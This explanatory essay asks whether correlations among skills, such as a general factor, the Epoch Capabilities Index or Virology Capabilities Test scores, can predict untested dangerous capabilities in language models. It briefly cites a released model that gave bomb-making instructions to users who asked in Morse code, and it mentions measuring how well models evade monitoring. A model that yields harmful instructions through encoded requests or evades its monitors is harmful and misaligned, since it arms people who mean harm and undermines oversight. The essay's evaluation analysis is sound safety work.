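# Can human skill correlations predict untested dangerous capabilities in language models?

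## How a skill is inferred from other skills

Evaluators of large language models want to know whether a model has skills that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through work with a dangerous virus. Often they cannot test such a skill directly, so they test a similar or much more general skill and infer from the result whether the model has the dangerous one. Psychologists have reasoned about people in this way for more than a century, because a person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. Researchers disagree about whether the same reasoning holds for language models.

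In April 2025, the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio published a test of 322 multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that go wrong in the laboratory, and OpenAI's model o3 outscored about 95 percent of the expert virologists who took it. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the result, treats a high score as "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability" and concludes that such models help anyone who works with viruses, including people who mean harm, to get past practical problems. That may well be right, but the test did not check whether anyone could fix a failing experiment by following the models' advice. Practical laboratory help is the target skill here, the hazardous ability that the evaluator wants to know about. The question set is a proxy test, a safer or cheaper test whose result is used to infer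 the target skill.

An evaluator could instead test the target skill directly by giving some novices the model and others only a search engine, then measuring the uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with ordinary resources. For the worst hazards, nobody can run the full experiment, because success would mean producing a working pathogen. Even legitimate researchers need certified facilities, security clearances and specialised training before they may handle agents such as SARS or H5N1 influenza.

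Cost, secrecy and time also make direct testing difficult. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a study of tests for AI systems that act on their own, says that long, realistic tasks may be the best predictors of general performance but are expensive to create, run and compare with human results. It therefore uses simple, automatically generated tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, on the hypothesis that these underlie success at long tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share. A laboratory study with volunteers can take months, and a developer may release another model before it ends.

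According to the same document, even direct tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a model that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. Evaluators will therefore continue to infer some capabilities from others, and they need to know how far they can rely on those inferences. The math for working this out comes from the study of human abilities.

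### What mental tests have in common

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1, one score exactly determines the other. At 0, a high score on one test gives no reason to expect a high or low score on the other. Below 0, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other.

The field is based on an observation that the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He compared six measures of schoolchildren: their standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical talent, and their ability to tell two tones apart. All fifteen pairs of measures correlated positively, from 0.40 for music and tone discrimination to 0.83 for classics and French, with an average of about 0.61. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test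 in a set correlates positively with every other, a positive manifold. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021), researchers have consistently replicated it since, however different the skills in the tests appear to be.

When all the correlations in a table are positive, a single number per person can summarise much of the table. That number is the person's position on a general factor, a statistical dimension that summarises what a set of scores has in common. Researchers can estimate it with principal component analysis or factor analysis. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes principal component analysis as forming weighted sums of the scores and finding how much of the variance, or differences among test takers, a few such sums can account for. Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved dimensions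 produce whatever the tests share, and treats the remainder of each test as specific skill and measurement error. In practice the two methods often give similar results, though principal component analysis does not account for error separately.

A loading is the strength of the tie between one test and such a dimension. In factor analysis a test with a loading of 0.8 on the general factor correlates with that factor at 0.8, and if two tests share nothing except the general factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings:

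correlation = loading of test A × loading of test B

Loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 thus give a correlation of 0.48. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies a version of this vocabulary to language models, with models replacing people and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) replacing mental tests. The general factor in the paper is the first principal component, and a benchmark's loading is its weight in that component.

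None of this shows why the scores vary together. Deary and colleagues call the general factor a universal statistical finding but say its cause remains a mystery.

Test performance also depends on abilities narrower than the general factor. The American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed test results from most of the twentieth century, covering 460 datasets according to Kyllonen's OECD chapter *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*. Carroll arranged human abilities in three layers, with general ability at the top. Below it are eight broad abilities, including fluid intelligence (reasoning through unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge, in practice much the same as verbal ability), general memory and visual perception. Each broad ability covers between four and fourteen narrow ones; fluid intelligence, for instance,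 includes induction and quantitative reasoning. Tests that draw on the same broad ability correlate more strongly with one another than with other tests. A person may therefore do well on a test through some combination of high general ability, talent for that type of test, skill at that particular test and having a good day.

How much does the top layer explain? About 40 percent of the differences among people, say Deary and colleagues, when a varied set of tests goes to a varied sample. Stankov (2020), in *Turtles All the Way Down*, argues for less. Carroll's survey found an average correlation of 0.29, from which Stankov derives a first component with about 35 percent of the variance. The step is easy to check. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component takes up a share of

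r + (1 − r) / k

and for twelve tests at 0.29 that comes to 35 percent. Stankov also reports that the share drops to around 25 percent once the set includes tasks that ordinary intelligence tests leave out, such as demanding tasks for the different senses, tests of mental speed, and decision-making. The size of the general factor thus depends partly on who chose the tests. On any of these figures, more than half of the variation among people lies outside it.

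### From one score to another

Suppose two skills correlate at 0.5 in some population, and that scores on both follow the usual bell curve. Measure each skill in standard deviations, the ordinary unit of spread: someone two standard deviations above average stands higher than about 98 people in 100. What should an evaluator expect of that person on the other skill? The best guess is the known score times the correlation:

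0.5 × 2 = 1

So the person should come out one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84 in 100. That is good, but it is a long way short of the first result. Nor will the guess be exact. The typical error is

√(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87

standard deviations, hardly less than the spread of 1 that an evaluator would face with no information at all. About two thirds of people with that first score will land between 0.13 and 1.87 on the other skill. One in eight will fall below the population average, and one in eight will match or beat their own first score.

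The table repeats the sum for other correlations, always for a person two standard deviations up on the tested skill.

| Correlation | Best guess for the other skill | Typical error | Chance of being below average on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.58 above average | 0.96 | 27% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 above average | 0.87 | 12% |
| 0.70 | 1.40 above average | 0.71 | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 1.80 above average | 0.44 | under 0.01% |

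Carroll's average correlation between human mental tests is 0.29. At that level, someone with an outstanding result on one test still has more than a one in four chance of being below average on another. At a correlation of 0.9, that chance is almost zero. The inference therefore depends heavily on the size of the correlation, and the fact that two skills are correlated is by itself a very weak premise.

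Spearman wrote that a correlation states a measured tendency and that, "so far from excluding deviations, it proclaims them". The best musician in the school he studied was far from the top intellectually, and he did not see this as a problem for his theory.

Giving more proxy tests helps only up to a point. Many tests together measure the general factor more precisely than one does. But if the target skill has a loading of 0.7 on that factor, even perfect knowledge of the factor predicts the skill with a correlation of only 0.7. The typical error is then 0.71 standard deviations, and adding more general tests can't reduce it further. To do better, the evaluator needs proxies that share something narrower with the target. A more important limit is that nobody can calculate the target skill's loading without scores on that skill.

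### A correlation belongs to a population

The figure of 0.5 in the example applies to one group of people, and it may be different in another group even if the tests are the same.

Spearman met this difficulty in results from Columbia University, where the average correlation between laboratory tests and students' academic standing came to a mere 0.06. He put most of the blame on hurried testing (twenty-two tests in forty-five minutes, along with notes on the shape of each student's nose and ears). But he also observed that university students are a selection of the ablest, hence more alike, and that likeness pushes correlations down. Statisticians now call this range restriction: the weakening of a correlation when only a narrow band of test takers enters the comparison. If selection on one skill shrinks the spread of scores on it to a fraction u of what it was, and the underlying relation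 is a straight line with even scatter, a correlation r becomes

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Halving the spread among the test takers lowers a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.28. The correlation falls because the test takers differ less from one another, even though the relationship between the skills has not changed.

Spearman also noted that marks in different subjects were less closely related at Columbia than at school. He thought a university was the wrong place to look for natural correspondences, because each student chooses studies that serve a main purpose and divides effort accordingly. So the correlations among people's skills depend partly on how they spend their time, and adults who specialise may show a different pattern from children who all take the same lessons.

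Language models differ from schoolchildren much more than Columbia students did. Krakauer points out that psychologists draw their subjects from a natural population, whereas developers design each model to improve on its predecessors, train it on text that overlaps heavily with other models' training text, and optimise it against benchmarks they know. The order of difficulty also differs between people and models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, which makes it harder to apply human correlations to models. A person who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do the simpler things that physics students do, so an examiner need not check those skills, but they have to be tested separately in a model.

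Kyllonen's chapter describes two concepts from educational testing that help explain what can go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that a test covers only part of the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, verbal ability includes following a paragraph, which a vocabulary test doesn't cover, but the test is still a useful sign of verbal ability because people who know many words usually follow paragraphs well. The other is teaching to the test, which means instruction in incidental features of a test that raises the score without improving the ability. Kyllonen still expects the framework of human abilities to be useful for machines. The framework can suggest which skills to test, but the correlations between those skills have to be measured in models.

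*Recent progress on the science of evaluations* cautions that factor-analysis results, even those from language models, are valid only for the models and data analyzed. A pattern among last year's models is evidence about this year's, but it remains unconfirmed until the new models are tested.

### Two meanings of "untested"

People call a model's skill untested in two situations, which need separate names because the evidence available in each is so different.

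One kind of inference fills in a missing score. Many models have taken a test of computer hacking, say, and a new model has not. The evaluator then has data on how results on that test relate to models' other scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for a model's general capability. For each benchmark, it also fits a curve to real models' scores that gives the expected result at each ECI value. The curve is S-shaped, flat near zero and near full marks. An evaluator can check it by held-out prediction, which means leaving out the scores of certain models, perhaps a whole family from one developer, predicting them from the others, and comparing the predictions with the actual scores. The new model may still be an exception, but the evaluator can learn from past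 cases how often exceptions occur and how large they are.

The other situation is a skill on which no model has a score. The evaluator then cannot fit a curve or calculate a loading, and has no held-out results from which to estimate the likely error. The link between proxy and target has to be inferred from people, from other skills that seem similar, or from an argument about what the target requires. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used factor analysis partly in the hope of better predictions, and judged that the large benchmarks of that time could not accurately predict a model's behaviour on an untested task. The inference in the virology commentary is of this kind. It relied on the practical nature of the questions and on experts' difficulty with them, without data comparing models' scores with laboratory results.

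Once someone directly tests a few models on a previously unmeasured skill, the problem becomes estimating the missing scores for the other models, though at first from only two or three data points.

### Errors in both directions

An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a model's target skill even when the correlation is known and the arithmetic is right. In the earlier example, a person scored two standard deviations above average on one skill, and its correlation with the other skill was 0.5. The best guess for the other skill is therefore one standard deviation above average. If that skill becomes dangerous at 1.5 standard deviations, an evaluator who relies on the best guess sees no danger, yet 28 percent of such people are above that level. If the evaluator lowers the alarm threshold to catch them, most of the alarms will be false.

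A false alarm may lead a developer to withhold a useful model or to block whole classes of questions from people who ask them for good reasons. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the safety report's warning that it can be difficult to restrict harmful uses in cybersecurity without slowing defensive work, such as developing AI agents that find weaknesses before attackers do. The safety report describes a similar tension in biology and chemistry.

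If a developer underestimates a model's dangerous skill, people get access to that skill before safeguards are ready. AI Frontiers stresses that building safeguards can take months, during which hundreds of millions of people may have access. The developer must first define what the model should refuse, then gather examples, train the model and its filters on them, test the filters and install them across its products. A developer can lift a needless restriction later, but it cannot recall a pathogen or a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already public. This is a good reason to lean towards caution when the hazard is extreme. However, caution does not make a weak proxy more accurate, and an evaluator who treats every high score as proof of danger will soon have trouble persuading anyone.

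The necessary margin for error depends on how a model's skills are related, and there are three main views. The first, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, is that a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so its general score is also a guide to its hazardous skills. The second treats a model's result on a demanding expert test much like a person's, as a sign that the model has the practical ability that usually goes with such a result. The third, Epoch AI's "contingent" world, is that developers must work on each ability separately, so a high score in one area is weak evidence of a skill that nobody has trained the model for.

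## The case for one general ability in language models

On the "deep" view, if a new model beats its predecessor at mathematics and programming, that alone is good evidence that it is also better at breaking into computer networks.

One reason to expect a general score to predict hazardous skills is that these skills consist largely of ordinary ones. Attacking a network and repairing a large program both require a model to read unfamiliar code, carry out a plan with many steps and detect when a step has failed. Rescuing a failed virus culture takes much the same knowledge and reasoning as rescuing any other cell culture. If that is right, developers can hardly raise a model's general ability without also raising its dangerous skills, even when they never train for them.

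### How strongly benchmark scores correlate

Epoch AI has calculated the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. Rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. It ignores the size of the gaps between models, which suits scores that flatten out near the top. The median correlation across all pairs is 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mixed group of the rest. The median is 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

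The small size of that drop matters for this view because, if coding and mathematics were largely separate abilities in models, scores should correlate far less across subjects than within them. For scores that follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.68 is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.70. At that correlation, a model two standard deviations above average in one subject would have a 2.5 percent chance of being below average in another, compared with 27 percent for people at Carroll's average correlation.

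These figures are rough. Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 by chance about one time in nine. The median of a hundred or more pairs is less noisy than the correlation for any single pair, though Epoch AI warns that the median also depends on how many years of model releases the benchmarks span.

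A fuller table of scores gives a similar result. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They chose how many dimensions to keep by parallel analysis, which keeps only those larger than the dimensions that appear in random numbers. Only one remained. It accounts for 75 percent of the variance, compared with about 40 percent for the general factor in people, and every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on it.

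Multiplying two benchmarks' loadings gives the correlation to expect between them. Even two benchmarks at the bottom of that range, with loadings of 0.76, should correlate at about 0.58. A typical loading is the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87, so a typical pair should correlate at 0.75. That is close to Epoch AI's median, although the two analyses used different sets of benchmarks and different measures of correlation. Ilić and Gignac had also reported a general factor in an earlier set of models.

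Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. This is a problem for the one-ability view, because ten tests that developers all care about may share a dimension that does not extend to a less popular skill.

The same paper provides some evidence on this from ten models that also took three tests adapted from neuropsychology. Their average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as the view would predict for tests outside the usual set. But one of the three was Raven's Progressive Matrices, which involves finding the missing piece of a pattern, and scores on its picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. Psychologists regard Raven's matrices as the classic measure of fluid intelligence in people, so this is about the last test one would expect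 to correlate weakly with a general factor. The sample is tiny, and the weak correlation may have more to do with reading images than with reasoning. Even so, an evaluator who assumed a high loading for this test based on the other ten would have been badly wrong.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Calculating correlations between benchmarks requires models scored on the same benchmarks, and most models have not been. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible scores. The ECI is based on their method for placing all these models on one scale. The method resembles item response theory, which comes from educational testing and allows comparison of students who sat different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

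The formula has three ingredients. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the bracket is zero and the expected score is 50 percent. The slope controls how fast scores rise around that point. On a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and models go from failing most tasks to passing most of them over a narrow range of capability.

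The following table gives the expected scores of a model with a capability of 1.5 and a successor with a capability of 2.1. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Expected score at C = 1.5 | Expected score at C = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.0 | 2 | 73% | 90% |
| Science questions | 2.0 | 1 | 38% | 52% |
| Hacking exercises | 1.8 | 3 | 29% | 71% |

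For the first model's hacking score, the value inside σ is 3 × (1.5 − 1.8) = −0.9, and σ(−0.9) is 0.29. An evaluator can also use the formula to estimate capability from a score. A score of 73 percent corresponds to a value of 1 inside σ, so a model with that score in school mathematics has a capability of 1.0 + 1/2 = 1.5. The evaluator can then predict a score of 29 percent on the hacking exercises without running any of them. The successor's hacking score is more than double the first model's, while its science score is 14 points higher. Both increases come from the same modest gain in general capability, so a headline about the sudden arrival of hacking skill would be misleading.

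Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together with the capabilities. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then predicts all 1,324 scores and keeps adjusting these values to make the sum of the squared errors, plus a mild penalty on extreme values, as small as it can.

Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does stretching the scale and adjusting the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one,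 which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

A model can score very differently on two tests of the same subject if one is much harder. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 mini with a general score (ECI) of 142. It scored 78 percent on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. Predicting these results from the model's general score would have required the curves for both tests.

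### How much one number predicts

Ho and colleagues tested how well a single number could describe a model, though they do not believe it can do so fully. Their formula fits the data fairly well. It accounts on average for 71 percent of the variance in scores (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and for 81 percent on those with more than 40. Even with an R² of 0.81, the spread of the errors is 44 percent of the spread of the original scores. The curves were also fitted using these same scores, and matching them is easier than predicting new ones.

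A better test uses a result from outside the 38 benchmarks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to predict the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, using about 60 percent of the models in METR's data, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. On the fitted line, GPT-5's lead of 1.05 units over GPT-4 corresponds to a time horizon about 48 times as long.

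Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than guessing the average. Some of these comparisons rest on very few models. Even so, a score pooled from mathematics, reading, games and much else predicted results on METR's software tasks better than a software benchmark did. If an evaluator has to choose, this is an argument for using a broad average rather than one proxy test that looks relevant.

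The result may carry over only partly to hazardous skills. Because the split was random, the models used to fit the line probably included close relatives of the test models, which makes this an easier test than predicting a whole unseen family. Software work is also already well represented among the 38 benchmarks, so success there shows that the method can predict performance on a new measure of a familiar kind of skill.

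Ho and colleagues tested whether scores rise together merely because developers train for all the popular benchmarks at once. They split recent benchmarks into those for which a leading developer had published a result and those for which none had, then estimated capabilities separately from each set. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first set. Leading models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the advantage equals a few months of progress at most, and a difference of that size could easily be chance. This is one of the better arguments for one general ability, because developers also have little reason to publicise hazardous skills, which makes those skills similar to the second set. It isn't conclusive, since a developer can train for a skill without publishing a score.

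Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. A separate Epoch AI analysis of much the same data, which Ho and colleagues cite, found a second dimension that matches this pattern. The prediction error for a given skill therefore depends partly on who built the model, and a general score cannot correct for that.

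The meaning of distances on the scale is also disputed. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* accepts that models differ along something like a general factor, and compares the ECI to an IQ score. But it points out that the gap between two models depends on the choice of the logistic curve, and that other curves can fit the scores equally well. Ho and colleagues tested one alternative, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it did about as well as the logistic curve in cross-validation, a procedure that repeatedly predicts some scores from the others.

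This makes it safer for an evaluator to predict which model will do better than to predict an exact score. In the invented example, the successor's higher place in the order is enough to predict that it will be better at hacking, but predicting a score of 71 percent also requires knowing the exact shape of the curve.

### Observational scaling laws and their successors

The idea of predicting skills from a summary of benchmark scores is older than the ECI. A scaling law predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers normally establish such a law by training a series of models, which is expensive. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which use existing models instead.

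Ruan and colleagues' method, as Ho and colleagues summarise it, begins with a principal component analysis of many models' benchmark scores. A few components explained much of the variance, and within certain model families they rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Ruan and colleagues then used the components in place of model size in a scaling law to predict performance on other tasks.

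Later work has been partly critical. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) argues that the main component in a principal component analysis is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns also objects that the method ignores measurement error, so its components pick up peculiarities of the benchmarks used. The thesis proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and these capabilities produce the scores, with some error. When fitted to a large public table of results, this model had no dominant factor and predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

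This undermines the view that the first component is an ability, but it matters less for forecasting. A proxy for model size will still predict dangerous skills as long as larger models keep acquiring them. It will stop doing so once developers find other ways to improve small models.

Developers have faced a similar problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies slow down together at common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's loss figures alongside trends in the ECI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. However, loss does not measure what a model gains from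 reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes the gap largely to reinforcement learning. Of Kaplan's examples, GPT-4.5 is the most awkward for a limit on loss (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). It had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

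Kaplan would therefore track general capability after all training is complete, but would also measure how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Those two measurements would be unnecessary if a general score revealed every dangerous skill. A leading developer that uses general scores extensively evidently does not trust them to do that.

### When the skill has no curve

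The scale already includes some skills close to the hazardous ones. Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, is among the 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' fit, so it has an estimated difficulty and slope. The reported R² figures are averages, so readers can't tell from them how well Cybench follows its curve, and Epoch AI now also publishes a separate index for cybersecurity. None of the 38 benchmarks was written to measure hazardous biology.

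Where a curve exists, an evaluator can use it to estimate a new model's score from an older model's. This is useful because published results often concern models that are already out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, placed the models from 12,668 academic papers on the ECI scale and found that the median paper had tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. Epoch AI puts recent progress among the best models at 14 points a year, which makes the lag about nine months.

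The formula needs a difficulty and a slope, and we have neither for a skill that nobody has tested. Suppose an untested skill has a slope of 3. The invented model from earlier, with a capability of 1.5, should succeed 82 percent of the time if the skill's difficulty is 1.0, but about 1 percent of the time if it is 3.0. Measuring the model's capability more precisely would not narrow that range. A very strong general factor would not narrow it either, because a general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how hard a new task is for all of them.

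Defenders of the view have two good replies. The first is that evaluators can still rank models on a skill without knowing its curve. As long as the slope is positive, a more capable model should do better at the skill, whatever its difficulty. If evaluators test the most capable model and find that it lacks a dangerous skill, they have some reason to clear every less capable model without testing it, which saves a great deal of work. This rule fails for specialised models. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, and a model trained mainly on biological data could be such a model.

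The other reply is that only two numbers are missing, so a few direct tests can supply them. Suppose evaluators run the invented hacking exercises on two models with capabilities of 1.5 and 2.1, and the scores are 29 and 71 percent. Those scores correspond to −0.9 and 0.9 inside σ. The slope is then the difference between these values divided by the difference in capability:

(0.9 − (−0.9)) / (2.1 − 1.5) = 3

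The difficulty lies halfway between the two models, at 1.8. Evaluators can now predict the result for every other model on the scale. Real scores are noisy, so they would want to test more than two models, but the number of expensive tests could still be small.

Estimating a skill's difficulty this way works badly before any model has acquired the skill, which is when evaluators most need the estimate. If all the models score close to zero, they all lie on the flat part of the curve, and a difficulty of 3 fits the results about as well as a difficulty of 5. Ho and colleagues see this in their newest benchmarks, on which few models do well, and think their estimates of those difficulties are probably too high. If evaluators overestimate the difficulty of a hazardous skill, they will expect the danger later than it comes. If the slope is also steep, models may go from almost never succeeding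 to succeeding often in one ordinary release.

Evaluators can get earlier warning by splitting the task into easier steps on which current models already score above zero. They must assume, though, that success on the steps leads to success on the whole task. When even the steps are too dangerous or too expensive to test, evaluators can't estimate difficulty from model scores, so they usually use how hard human experts find the work.

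## The case for reading expert tests as they are read for people

A virologist who can work out on paper why an experiment failed has almost certainly spent years in a laboratory, because people rarely pick up such knowledge any other way. An employer who reads a good answer will therefore also assume skills and habits that the question did not test, such as clean technique, an eye for healthy cells and running controls. Some evaluators would make part of the same inference about a model that passes a hard test written by experts. The model won't have the manual skill or the trained eye, but it probably has related knowledge beyond the questions it answered.

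An evaluator can apply this reasoning to a single model on the day of its release, because it compares the model with human experts rather than with other models. The evaluator can judge from the experts' scores how hard the questions are, and from their careers what kind of person can answer them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, can predict a score on a new test only after several other models have taken it.

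### From general science to virology

AI Frontiers also makes a less direct argument, that models are reaching doctoral level in the other sciences and so "we should expect the same to be true in virology".

That inference fails for people. A doctorate in physics doesn't show that someone can grow a virus, and even virologists mostly know their own specialities. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio gave each expert they tested only questions from that person's specialities. A model differs because it learned physics and virology from the same enormous body of text. The argument therefore rests mainly on how developers train models, and hardly at all on how human skills correlate.

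Research on people suggests relying on the test closer to the skill in question, where there is one. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found that scores on written judgement tests correlated at 0.32 with outcomes similar to what the tests measured and at 0.17 with other outcomes. QIC-WD's *Job Knowledge Tests* (2020), a summary of hiring research, likewise concludes that tests of job-specific knowledge work better than general ones, particularly for complex jobs.

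How models compare with experts also varies within biology, even among tests of laboratory troubleshooting. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 78 percent on ProtocolQA, a test about faults in laboratory protocols, where experts averaged 79 percent. On the harder BioLP-bench, o4-mini scored 34 percent and experts scored 38 percent. On the virology test, o3 scored almost twice the experts' average.

Such scores also don't always rise together. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on the virology test, up from 65.5 for Grok 4.5, while its score on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA fell from 87.0 to 79.6. One pair of models doesn't prove much, and the fall may be partly noise. Still, an evaluator with only the ProtocolQA results would have concluded that the newer model was worse at troubleshooting. Strength in other sciences is a good reason to expect a high virology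 score, but the virology test itself is much better evidence.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

That test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), has 322 questions that its developers wrote with 57 virologists. Many questions come from obscure practical problems in the virologists' own experiments, and many include an image. The writers looked for problems that a search engine would not easily solve, and experts reviewed the questions.

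SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, says the test covers isolating viruses, altering their genes, growing tissue and working out why experiments fail. It leaves out general molecular biology and anything openly hazardous, so even a perfect score would reflect performance only on work adjacent to making a weapon.

The experts averaged 22.1 percent with internet access. Their score was low partly because the VCT gives credit for a question only if the test taker selects all the correct answers. This rule also magnifies differences in knowledge. Suppose every question had five statements, and a test taker judged each one independently. Someone who judged 74 percent of the statements correctly would get 0.74⁵, or 22 percent, of the questions right. Someone who judged 85 percent correctly would get 44 percent. So a model can double the experts' score with a much smaller advantage in knowledge.

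| Test taker | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, each in their own specialities | 2025 | 22.1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 67.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |
| Beam | November 2026 | 52% |

The GPT-5.5 version outscored every expert who had taken the VCT, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before in SecureBio's testing. By November, the same score tied for third among the 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The best models still get about a third of the questions wrong, so the test can still separate them. By contrast, the best models quickly came to score near the ceiling on most public multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

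Different testers' scores are only roughly comparable. When Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59 percent to 55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59, although neither model had changed. Grok's lead of more than eight points is probably too large to come from differences in test setup alone, but xAI ran that test itself.

The comparison with people is imperfect because virologists took the test alone, whereas in a laboratory they would ask a colleague. Open Philanthropy has funded a comparison between models and experts who work as a group.

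### Different conclusions from similar scores

The VCT's developers claim that it measures practical knowledge, including tacit knowledge, which researchers normally pick up by working beside others and seldom write down. SecureBio calls the VCT its flagship test of tacit knowledge. A written test of tacit knowledge involves some tension, because a question can include only what somebody has managed to put into words or a picture. Because help with this kind of knowledge can also serve people who mean harm, the developers want safeguards.

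People who read expert tests this way do not claim to have measured uplift. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists, among its plans for the following year, learning more about how advances in AI "translate to actual risk". AI Frontiers makes the stronger claim that the results demonstrate an increase in biological risk, but it accepted in April 2025 that no freely available model could make and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

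Developers disagree about what a high VCT score means. Anthropic treats any score at or above the experts' average as notable. It cites Claude Mythos 5.1's score, together with other tests, as evidence that the model may significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. xAI reports a higher score, three times the experts' average, and concludes that its model offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor".

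AI Frontiers had criticized conclusions like xAI's, arguing that some companies set their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist, who has the skill to do harm, would count as harmless. The criticism is fair if a score means the same thing in a model as in a virologist. However, the virologist who scores 22 percent on the VCT is dangerous partly because of abilities the test does not measure, and a model that scores 67 percent may lack them.

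### How well written tests predict practical skill in people

Medical educators distinguish four levels of competence, known as Miller's pyramid: a student *knows*, *knows how*, *shows how* and *does*. Multiple-choice questions can test the first two, according to *The Relation Between Students' Theoretical Knowledge and Practical Skills in Endodontics*. To infer the upper levels from the lower ones, an examiner needs to know how strongly they correlate.

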